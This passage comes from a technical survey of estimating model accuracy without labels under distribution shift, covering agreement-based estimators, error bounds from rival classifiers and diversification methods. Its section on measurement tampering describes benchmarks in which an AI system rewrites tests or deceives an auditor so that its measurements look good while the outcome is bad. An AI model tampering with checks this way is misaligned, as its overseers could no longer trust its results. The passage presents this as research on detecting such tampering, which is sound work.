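3. Apply the probit transform to these agreement rates and fit Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b. If the points don't lie close to a line, don't rely on the estimate.
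4. Estimate each network's target accuracy as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

Suppose the slope a is 0.8, the intercept b is −0.5 and a network has 95% source accuracy. The probit transform turns 95% into 1.645. Then 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.5 = 0.816, which converts back to a target accuracy of about 79%.

Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often a particular pair agrees on the target. For each pair, it sets

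average Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [average Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)]

and then finds the accuracies that best fit the equations for all pairs, which takes at least three networks. Say two networks with 95% source accuracy agree on 93% of source inputs. The line above implies that they should agree on 75% of target inputs. If they agree on only 72%, this pair's equation gives an average target accuracy of 76% instead of 79%.

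The table gives R² for the agreement line, then the MAE of four estimators in percentage points, including plain disagreement.

| Target data | R² | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the data collection | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another repeat | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
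| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17, a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

On datasets where the linear fit was strong, ALine-D's estimates were usually only slightly better than ATC's, and they were worse on ImageNet-V2. ATC was least accurate for weak networks, while ALine-D was about equally accurate for weak and strong ones. ALine-D's largest error on these datasets was on CIFAR-10.2, the only one where the slopes for agreement and accuracy differed significantly (0.84 and 0.77).

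Neither accuracy nor agreement follows a linear trend on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The estimates there are off by about five points, but users can tell from the low R² that they may be unreliable, a check that ATC and DoC don't provide.

Agreement on the line works only with neural networks. Random forests, nearest neighbours and other classical models can have an agreement line, but its slope and intercept don't match those of their accuracy line. Nobody has fully explained why neural networks are different. Users don't necessarily have to train many networks, because snapshots from a single training run gave accuracy estimates with a mean absolute error of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

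### Strengthening the line with test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network using unlabelled target inputs. A simple form takes the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal features and recomputes them from target inputs. TENT also tunes the rescaling to make the predictions more confident. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that adaptation can produce a strong linear relationship between source and target accuracy across models where there was only a weak one, and can do the same for agreement. On Camelyon17, TENT raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement.

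| Target data | Network error, before → after TENT | ALine-D's MAE, before → after TENT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 31.4% → 15.4% | 5.9 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 59.0% → 41.1% | 7.2 → 0.9 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 80.4% → 56.6% | 6.0 → 4.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 34.1% → 14.4% | 13.5 → 2.3 |
| iWildCam | 50.3% → 47.4% | 2.8 → 3.0 |

ALine-D's starting error on Camelyon17 was more than twice that in the study by Baek and colleagues, which tested a different set of networks. When the networks don't fall on a line, the result can depend heavily on which ones are in the set.

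The likely explanation comes from Miller and colleagues' theory, in which a perfect line appears if the shift changes only the scale of the data. Kim and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, using the features that feed each network's last layer. Before adaptation, a class's average features pointed in noticeably different directions on source and target, with a cosine similarity of 0.69. TENT raised the similarity to 0.99, and the change in scale alone then predicted a slope of 0.75, close to the measured 0.78.

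Adapted networks can form a strong line without recovering their accuracy. On ImageNet images with one type of noise, the line was clear, but target accuracy stayed about 40 points below source accuracy. Adaptation also helps less with networks that lack batch normalisation, the layer that stores the averages and spreads. The estimate applies only to the adapted network, so a hospital with approval for only the original network can't use the estimate.

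### Fine-tuned foundation models

Developers pretrain foundation models on very large collections of data. If a developer fine-tunes one several times for a new task, the copies may stay so similar that they make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ: giving each one random starting weights in its last layer, showing it the training data in a different order, or training it on a different 10% of the data.

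The table gives ALine-D's average error as a percentage of the true score, so 10% means five points if the true accuracy is 50%.

| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10, corruptions | Questions about Reddit posts | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Choice of data | 35.9% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

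Copies that differed only in their training data or its order agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, although their accuracy had fallen. The agreement line was therefore too close to the diagonal, and the estimates were too high. R² can't reveal this problem because the points still fit a line well, even though its slope was wrong.

Fine-tuned copies of different language models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, also formed a matching pair of lines. With this mixed group, ALine-D's error on the Reddit questions was 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for ATC. On ImageNet-V2, where the group consisted of classifiers built on CLIP, ATC did better, with an error of 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-D. The agreement method did not work reliably for pretrained models without fine-tuning, so it can't be used on models that people only prompt.

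### When models share a shortcut

Agreement on the line tolerates some shared mistakes, as long as agreement falls in step with accuracy. A shared shortcut can break that connection completely. Suppose every network in a group classifies Colored MNIST images by colour alone, and the networks differ only in how reliably they detect it. Colour is equally easy to detect in the source and target domains, so each pair of networks agrees equally often in both. The agreement line has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and an R² of 1. For a network that detects colour perfectly, the method estimates a target accuracy of 85%, the same as its source accuracy, but its true target accuracy is 10%.

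The label-free check passes here because it tests only whether the agreement rates form a line. The true accuracies slope the other way, since the networks that detect colour best make the most mistakes in the test domain. Adding more networks of the same kind would make the wrong estimate look more certain. A network that used shape would disagree with the others, but we couldn't tell from unlabelled images which was right.

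### Shared errors in language models

Many developers use one language model to check another, which assumes that the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models), compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed the random rate. But models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

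Agreement can be much weaker evidence of accuracy when models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they are both wrong on 12% of questions and pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, about 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

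Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the simpler case where two models judge whether claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With two error rates of 10%, independent models would both accept 1% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 3.7%.

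The study covered 15 open-weight models. On three of its datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. Pairing models from different families helped little. When the researchers used one kind of linear classifier to read verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second model's accuracy therefore probably matters more than who made it.

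Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. On the same three datasets, this test proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The test misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

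Other results from 2026 point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
- *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) asked three models to diagnose why students were struggling in maths tutoring sessions. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.
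- Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Confident mistakes recurred across models from different providers more often than chance would explain.

Agreement can still track accuracy very well when most models are right. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well four models read the direction of symbols on eye charts. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, agreement with the majority answer had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. On one chart, however, all the symbols pointed right, and the majority was correct because the models shared a bias towards answering "right". On a chart where every symbol pointed left, the same bias could have made the models agree on a wrong answer.

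### An outside model as a second opinion

If networks trained on the same data share its shortcuts, a model trained on different data might notice their mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, published in June, use CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, in this way. Their method is called FRAP, and it has four steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each target image matches the name of each class. FRAP converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, choosing the temperature that brings them closest to the original model's probabilities across the target images.
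2. It averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. It multiplies the original model's probability for each class by the averaged probability and adds up the results. This score is high if the original model is confident and CLIP agrees.
4. It sets a threshold on this score using labelled source images, then estimates the target error in the same way as ATC.

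Suppose the original model gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog. If CLIP gives 70% to "cat", the average for "cat" is about 81% and the score is 0.75. If CLIP gives 70% to "dog" instead, the average for "cat" falls to about 64% and the score falls to 0.61. With a threshold of 0.7, FRAP would count the original model's prediction as a mistake only in the second case.

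Across 18 test sets, FRAP with CLIP had an average MAE of 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for COTT (the best earlier method), 8.5 for ATC and 14.9 for plain disagreement. Its performance relative to earlier methods varied widely between datasets. FRAP was off by 2.1 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10, where the best earlier method was off by 7.0, but by 12.4 points on shifted handwritten digits, where DoC was off by only 2.0.

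The outside model contributed less than these averages might suggest. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average MAE rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave 10.3 points, so the combination was better than CLIP alone. Adjusting the temperature also helped, since the average MAE with CLIP was 8.2 points without it. But FRAP's way of choosing the temperature was not clearly better than a well-chosen fixed temperature, which gave 6.6 points with CLIP. SigLIP did better with a fixed temperature (5.7 points) than with the one FRAP chose (7.3 points).

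FRAP assumes that the outside model can recognise the classes from their names, that its confidence is informative and that it doesn't share too many of the original model's mistakes on the target. The first assumption is reasonable for cats and dogs but less so for specialised images. On FMoW satellite images, FRAP with CLIP was off by 3.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the better of two versions of ATC. Li and colleagues did not test medical scans, where CLIP may recognise the classes much less well than the hospital's own model. The last assumption is also uncertain for everyday photographs, because the web images used to train an outside model probably show most cows on grass too.

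## Rival classifiers that fit the same labels

Networks trained on the same labels often learn the same shortcut, so their agreement can be poor evidence that they are right. Researchers can instead train a second classifier to match the original model on source inputs but disagree with it on as many unlabelled target inputs as possible. If it can do this for many target inputs, the source labels don't determine those answers, and the original model could be wrong about them. If it can do this for only a few, there are fewer answers that the original model could have got wrong.

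Some researchers use the amount of disagreement to put an upper limit on the original model's error. Others keep the rival classifiers, hoping that one relies on the feature the labellers had in mind.

### A bound on the target error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, call their version of the bound Dis². Let ε_S(f, g) be the share of source inputs on which two classifiers f and g give different answers, and ε_T(f, g) the same share for target inputs. Their disagreement discrepancy is

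Δ(f, g) = ε_T(f, g) − ε_S(f, g)

Now let f be the model and y* the rule that produces the true labels. Then ε_S(f, y*) is the model's source error and ε_T(f, y*) is its target error, so

target error = source error + Δ(f, y*)

This is true by definition, but computing Δ(f, y*) takes target labels. Dis² replaces y* with a rival classifier c, called the critic, and trains it to make Δ(f, c) as large as possible. Measuring Δ(f, c) takes only inputs. The method then assumes that

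Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, c)

In other words, moving to the target increases the model's disagreement with the true labels by no more than it increases its disagreement with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg find this plausible because nobody chose the true labels to make this model fail, whereas the critic is trained to disagree with it there.

If the assumption holds, then with probability 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + Δ(f, c) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T))

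where the first two terms on the right are measurements on n_S held-out source examples and n_T target inputs. The last term is a margin for sampling error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Each source example can add −1, 0 or 1 to the total, while a target input can add only 0 or 1. The wider range for source examples is the reason for the 4.

Suppose a model has a source error of 5%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 22 points, and adding it to the source error gives 27%. With 5,000 examples from each distribution and a 1% failure probability, the bound adds a margin of 4.8 points. The target error is then at most 31.8%, if the assumption holds.

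In the clinic example, the model predicts illness from a cough and has a source error of 20%. The best critic predicts that everyone is ill, so it disagrees with the model about patients without a cough, who make up 60% of the source and 84% of the target. Under the assumption, and ignoring sampling error, the target error is therefore at most 20 + (84 − 60) = 44%. This bound covers both the 23% error under covariate shift and the 12% error under label shift, so nobody has to choose between them. It doesn't cover unrestricted concept shift, under which the error could be 100%.

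### Choosing and training the critic

A flexible enough network could copy the model on every source input and contradict it on every target input, as long as it could tell the two sets apart. The bound would then be at least 100%, which is useless. But if the critics are too limited, it's possible that none disagrees with the model as much as the true labels do. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear classifiers on the original network's internal features, or just its logits. They cite earlier evidence that a linear classifier on such features can still be accurate after a large shift.

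An older bound on target error, from Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), uses the HΔH-divergence, which is the largest change in disagreement between source and target over all pairs of classifiers in a class H. The bound is the sum of the source error, this divergence, and the lowest combined source and target error that any one classifier in H can reach. It is usually very loose because it has to hold for every classifier in H. Dis² has to hold only for the model in use, so it fixes that model as one member of the pair and searches for the other.

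In Rosenfeld and Garg's example, a drawing of circles and squares, two straight lines agree on every source point but disagree on every target point, so the HΔH-divergence is at its maximum and the older bound is useless. But no straight line that fits the source can disagree with the model on more than about half of the target, so Dis² limits the error to about 50%.

The training loss for the critic has two parts. On source inputs, ordinary cross-entropy rewards it for matching the model's answers. On target inputs, the loss is

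ln(1 + exp(z_y − z̄)) / ln 2

where y is the model's answer, z_y is the critic's logit for that answer and z̄ is the average of its other logits. The loss falls as z_y drops below the others. An earlier method simply reversed the sign of the cross-entropy, which lets a critic keep lowering its loss by becoming more extreme on a few inputs. The critics trained that way reached an average discrepancy of 16.9 points on held-out data, compared with 33.2 for the new loss. A poor search is dangerous here because it makes the bound too low.

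### How often the bound holds

Rosenfeld and Garg tested Dis² on 11 image datasets, including satellite images, tumours and new subclasses of familiar objects. The table compares Dis² with confidence-based estimates such as average thresholded confidence (ATC). Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The last column gives each method's average overestimate of accuracy in the cases it didn't cover.

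| Method | MAE | Coverage | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dis², critic uses all features | 28.1 | 100% | None |
| Dis², critic uses logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Dis², logits, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 |
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |

Low coverage alone isn't a fault in an estimate, since one that is too high as often as too low would have a coverage of about 50%. But ATC's coverage of 30% means that it overestimated accuracy in most cases, and its errors grew as the true accuracy fell. Dis² is much more conservative, which accounts for most of its MAE of 15.0 points.

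Subtracting a fixed amount from ATC's accuracy estimates also makes them more conservative. Rosenfeld and Garg chose the amount to reach 95% coverage on all but one dataset, then tested it on the remaining dataset. ATC's coverage rose to 94.4% and its MAE to 15.0 points, the same as for Dis². But when it still overestimated accuracy, it did so by 8.8 points on average. Someone who can tolerate an occasional large overestimate would therefore gain little from training a critic.

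The coverage of Dis² depends heavily on the sampling margin, falling from 98.9% to 75.6% without it. Some of the datasets have only 68 target examples, for which the margin is at least 18 points, so chance could explain some of the failures without it. But the margin may also be masking cases where the critic's discrepancy is too small. More target inputs would shrink the margin and expose any such cases.

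Target labels can sometimes confirm the assumption. For shifts with at least 500 target examples, Rosenfeld and Garg tested whether the measured error was far enough below the bound to rule out chance, allowing a one-in-a-million probability of a mistake. This confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of the shifts when the critic used all features, but for only 25.7% when it used logits. The other cases are undecided. The evidence for the logit version, which gives the more useful bound, is therefore mainly that it has rarely failed so far.

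### When no critic finds the error

The bound is less reliable for networks whose training makes source and target inputs hard to distinguish. Domain-adversarial training does this by adjusting a network's features until a second classifier can no longer predict from them which distribution an input came from. The aim is for the network to work equally well on both.

A good critic could be turned into such a classifier by labelling an input "target" whenever the model and the critic disagree, and "source" otherwise. On an even mix of the two, its accuracy would be (1 + Δ)/2, or 61% for the discrepancy of 22 points in the example above. Domain-adversarial training removes the information this classifier would need, so it also removes the critics with large discrepancies. But the true labels don't change, and the model may still be wrong about many target inputs. For networks trained this way,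 the coverage of Dis² with logits fell to 75.0%, and when its bounds failed, they overestimated accuracy by 5.3 points on average. Critics that used all the features still gave valid bounds in every case.

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption, which is an advantage over methods whose conditions are hard to interpret. The assumption is also easy to check in simple cases. It holds if the true rule is one of the available critics, because the best critic's discrepancy is then by definition at least as large as the true rule's. It can fail when the features lack something that the true rule needs.

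Suppose a model trained on Colored MNIST uses only colour, and its features record nothing else. Its error is 15% in training and 90% in the test domain. Red and green are about equally common in both domains, so a critic that changes the answer for red images disagrees with the model on about half of the images in each, which gives a discrepancy of zero. Dis² would therefore limit the test error to 15% plus the sampling margin, although the actual error is 90%.

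Adding shape to the features would help. Shape and colour indicate different labels in 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, so the best critic, which uses shape, gives a bound of 15 + 37.5 = 52.5%. This is still far below 90% because p(y∣x) differs between the domains, while a critic applies one rule to both. Dis² can cover some changes in p(y∣x), as it did for the clinic, but it does not protect against an arbitrary concept shift.

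### Labels that fit two rules

In Colored MNIST, some training images have the colour that usually goes with the other label. When a spurious correlation is complete, there are no such exceptions. If every training waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background both fit every label, no matter how much source data there is.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, treat this as a case of underspecification, where several plausible rules describe the data equally well. They consider all classifiers whose source loss is at most a small number ε. This set is far too large to search, so they simplify it by treating two classifiers as the same if they give the same answer on every unlabelled target input.

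Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. Each head learns to predict the source labels, while an extra loss makes the heads' predictions on the target inputs statistically independent. The extra loss is the mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, b) ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the probability that one head predicts a and the other predicts b. It is zero if knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over complete disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer still relies on the same feature. An optional third term keeps each head from predicting a single label for the whole target.

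Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, made the other choice. Their method, D-BAT, trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the source labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. With two classes, its loss on each of these inputs is

−ln[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. If both give 90% to the same class, the loss is 1.71. If they give 90% to opposite classes, it falls to 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method from the same reasoning as Dis². A rival that fits the source and disagrees as much as possible on the target limits how wrong the first model can be.

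Both methods can recover rules that ordinary training misses. On a version of Waterbirds with a complete spurious correlation, the better DivDis head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 36.0% for the better of two independently trained models. On digits where each digit always had its own colour in training, D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3% to 90.2%. On Camelyon17 tumour images, it raised accuracy at a new hospital from 80.3% to 93.1%, or to 88.8% when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital. On photographs of household and office objects, D-BAT's accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training.

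### How often the rules differ on the target

Suppose there are 100 unlabelled pictures of birds. Forty show waterbirds on water, 40 show landbirds on land, 10 show waterbirds on land and 10 show landbirds on water. The bird rule and the background rule disagree on the last 20 pictures, or 20% of the set. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call this percentage the mix rate in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*.

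These two rules don't achieve the lowest possible target loss under either DivDis or D-BAT. Independent heads that each predict "waterbird" half the time would differ on 50 of the 100 pictures, 30 more than these rules do, and DivDis rewards that extra disagreement. D-BAT rewards disagreement on all 100. The source labels discourage the extra disagreement, because most of the pictures look like training pictures on which the heads must agree. The outcome depends on how the developer weights each part of the loss.

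ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues propose, asks for only a minimum amount of disagreement. For two heads and two classes, it works as follows:

1. Choose a lower limit for the mix rate, say 10%.
2. For each unlabelled input, use the heads' probabilities to calculate how likely it is that head 1 should answer 0 and head 2 should answer 1. Do the same for the reverse.
3. Select the inputs with the highest probability for each combination. With 100 pictures and a limit of 10%, this means five for each.
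4. Train the heads to give those answers on the selected inputs and the correct labels on source examples. Ignore the other target inputs.
5. Repeat with the updated heads, raising the share of selected inputs gradually from zero to the chosen limit.

The heads thus learn to disagree more confidently where they already disagree most. When one mismatched combination is much rarer than the other in a dataset, a variant of the method pools both kinds of disagreement and selects the most likely ones.

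Daniels and colleagues prove when the true pair of rules has the lowest possible loss on the target.

| Method | What the target loss rewards | Mix rate at which the true rules minimise it |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Independent answers | 50%, if each rule splits the inputs evenly |
| D-BAT | Disagreement on every input | 100% |
| ACE | Confident disagreement on a minimum share | Any rate at or above the chosen limit |

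The loss can favour the true rules over all others only if this condition is met, but even then training may not find them. Ordinary ERM also meets the condition, since both rules fit the source labels perfectly, yet it usually returns only the easier one.

### Results when the assumption is wrong

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had already found that the two older methods, D-BAT and DivDis, depend heavily on the mix rate. They used images that combine a handwritten digit with a car or truck, and varied the mix rate, which is how often the usual pairing breaks in the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best at 100% and DivDis at 50%. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from these values, and changing the weight of the disagreement loss or training more rivals did not make up for the drop.

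Daniels and colleagues ran a similar test on six image, text and synthetic datasets, with mix rates from 10% to 100%. They scored each method on both rules, so a pair of heads did well only if one learned the intended feature and the other learned the spurious one. With a limit of 10%, ACE did best when the true rate was 10% and got worse as the rate rose. With a limit of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above, and poorly below. ACE is less sensitive than the older methods, but a limit that is too high still forces false disagreements, and one that is too low leaves useful inputs out of training.

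They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds data, where the spurious correlation is incomplete. The ± figures show the spread across training runs.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| ACE, 10% limit | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| ACE, 50% limit | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
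| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |

ACE with the higher limit separated the two features much more cleanly than DivDis, as its background accuracy shows. Its lead in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs, so it could be due to chance. The D-BAT result is very different from the 88.7% bird accuracy that Pagliardini and colleagues reported on Waterbirds. They had found disagreement weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective, while Daniels and colleagues, who chose settings without target labels, used 0.15. These results suggest that D-BAT can work well but is hard to tune without target labels.

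Choosing ACE's limit is also difficult. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several limits and keeping the highest one that doesn't cause a clear rise in the loss on held-out source and unlabelled target data. This gave a strong signal on the artificial datasets and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. But they used the true mix rates and test results to decide how large a rise was acceptable, and they call this threshold ad hoc. Nobody has shown that the same threshold works on a new dataset.

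### Whether the true rule is simple

All these methods depend on the true rule being easy for a network to learn. Pagliardini and colleagues say that D-BAT looks for the best rule among the few simplest ones. Rosenfeld and Garg apply a similar principle to Dis². If every reasonably simple rule that fits the source data implies a low target error, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated true rule.

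Disagreement alone is a weak guide because classifiers can disagree in so many ways. A hundred unlabelled inputs with two classes have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, and a large enough network could produce any of them while still fitting the source data. Benoit and colleagues prove that there can be 199 rules for these inputs such that every pair disagrees on at least half of the inputs and no rule is more than 50% accurate. Two heads can be enough in practice only if training tends to produce certain rules and the true one happens to be among them.

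Which rules a network favours depends on its design. Benoit and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups and used these as the true labels. They then found two other ways to label the images, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily and one that suits ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The training set contained only images on which all three labels matched. They ran D-BAT with two unlabelled sets. In each, the true labels were always the opposite of one network's favoured rule and unrelated to the other's.

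| Unlabelled images contradict | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that suits the fully connected network | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The rule that suits ResNet-18 | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The training data and the true labels were the same throughout. Changing only the unlabelled images reversed which network worked, and the other network did little better than guessing. The researchers designed the experiment to produce this effect, so the size of the difference isn't typical. But they also found gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best and second-best pretrained networks on Waterbirds and on photographs of objects. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict how well it would do.

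Training more rivals did not solve the problem. With the second-best network for Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% whether it trained two models or five, and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. This is a serious weakness, because the main attraction of these methods is that training more candidates should make it more likely that one of them is right.

If target inputs look different from source inputs, a head can also satisfy the losses by learning to tell them apart and changing its answers only on the target. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when this is easier than learning a different useful feature, and Daniels and colleagues describe a similar risk for ACE. For example, an ecologist's new camera might put the date stamp in a different corner. A rival classifier could use the stamp's position to decide when to disagree and learn nothing new about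 animals.

### Which rule was meant

Even a successful search produces a list of candidates without identifying the right one. If all the training pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, one user might want to sort pictures by bird and another by habitat. The head that sorts by bird and the head that sorts by habitat would both have learned something real. Both users would have the same training data and unlabelled pictures, so the data could not show which head each user wants.

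The accuracy figures above mostly describe the better candidate, chosen using target labels. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels to choose a DivDis head, while Benoit and colleagues assumed a perfect choice. A few well-chosen labels are often enough, and a person can sometimes choose without any. For the images that combine a digit with a vehicle, Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that influenced each head. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew that the labels described vehicles could pick the right head from a single picture. This works when the features occupy different parts of an image, but it would be much harder for two features of the same tumour.

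### Detecting measurement tampering

In some problems, the way the two rules can differ shows which one is right. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets for such a problem. The datasets model a setting in which overseers judge an AI system's work by several measurements. For instance, a programming system that has to pass a set of tests could change the tests instead of fixing the program. All the measurements would then look good even though the outcome was bad.

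Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the true outcome, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The detector's developer can't use the true outcomes in the untrusted part. Roger and colleagues call an example a real positive if the measurements and the outcome are all good, and a fake positive if the measurements are all good but the outcome is not. They score a detector by its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones.

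One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a vault starts with a diamond inside. Some lines of code are meant to protect the diamond and others to steal it. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and changes the functions that report shine and contents. Another dataset has stories about an AI system with a profit target, and some of the stories describe plans to deceive an auditor. GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcomes, so its mistakes could affect the scores.

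In the trusted part, "the measurements are good" and "the outcome is good" are true of exactly the same examples. Because this is a complete spurious correlation, Daniels and colleagues applied ACE, with the trusted examples as the source and the untrusted ones as unlabelled target inputs. A good outcome almost always produces good measurements, so the two rules should rarely differ except when the measurements are good and the outcome is bad. The researchers therefore trained the heads to disagree only in that direction. The head that outputs "bad" when the heads disagree is meant to track the outcome, so choosing it requires no target labels.

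They tested ACE on the diamond programs and the stories. The most accurate method on both was a linear classifier proposed by Roger and colleagues. It is trained to recognise examples where some measurements are good and others bad, since such mixed results can be traces of failed tampering. The classifier's AUROC was 0.985 on the programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the programs. On the stories, ACE did worse than the classifier, but better than DivDis and much better than simple baselines, such as training only on the trusted examples.

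ACE achieved this result without using any of the untrusted measurements. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could therefore be useful against a system that never leaves traces of failed tampering. Their experiments don't test this, because both datasets contain such traces. Roger and colleagues' other two datasets have no strong traces. In one of them, the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is correct, and none of the original techniques clearly improved on the simple baselines.

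The experiments also favoured ACE because its lower limit of 10% was close to the actual share of fake positives among the untrusted examples. An overseer wouldn't normally know how often a system tampers. If it tampered in only 1% of cases, a limit of 10% would train the detector to treat many honest successes as fakes.

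## How label-free estimates compare across 29 datasets

People who propose a label-free estimator usually test it on models and datasets they chose themselves, which makes it hard to tell which method works best. *ODP-Bench*, a 2025 comparison, tests ten estimators on the same 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models, with 30 to 120 models per dataset. It leaves out methods that need extra training, including bounds based on rival classifiers.

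### Ranking models and estimating accuracy

Some estimators return a score instead of an accuracy figure, so the team measured whether each method put the models in the right order. They ranked the n models for a dataset by score and by true accuracy, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

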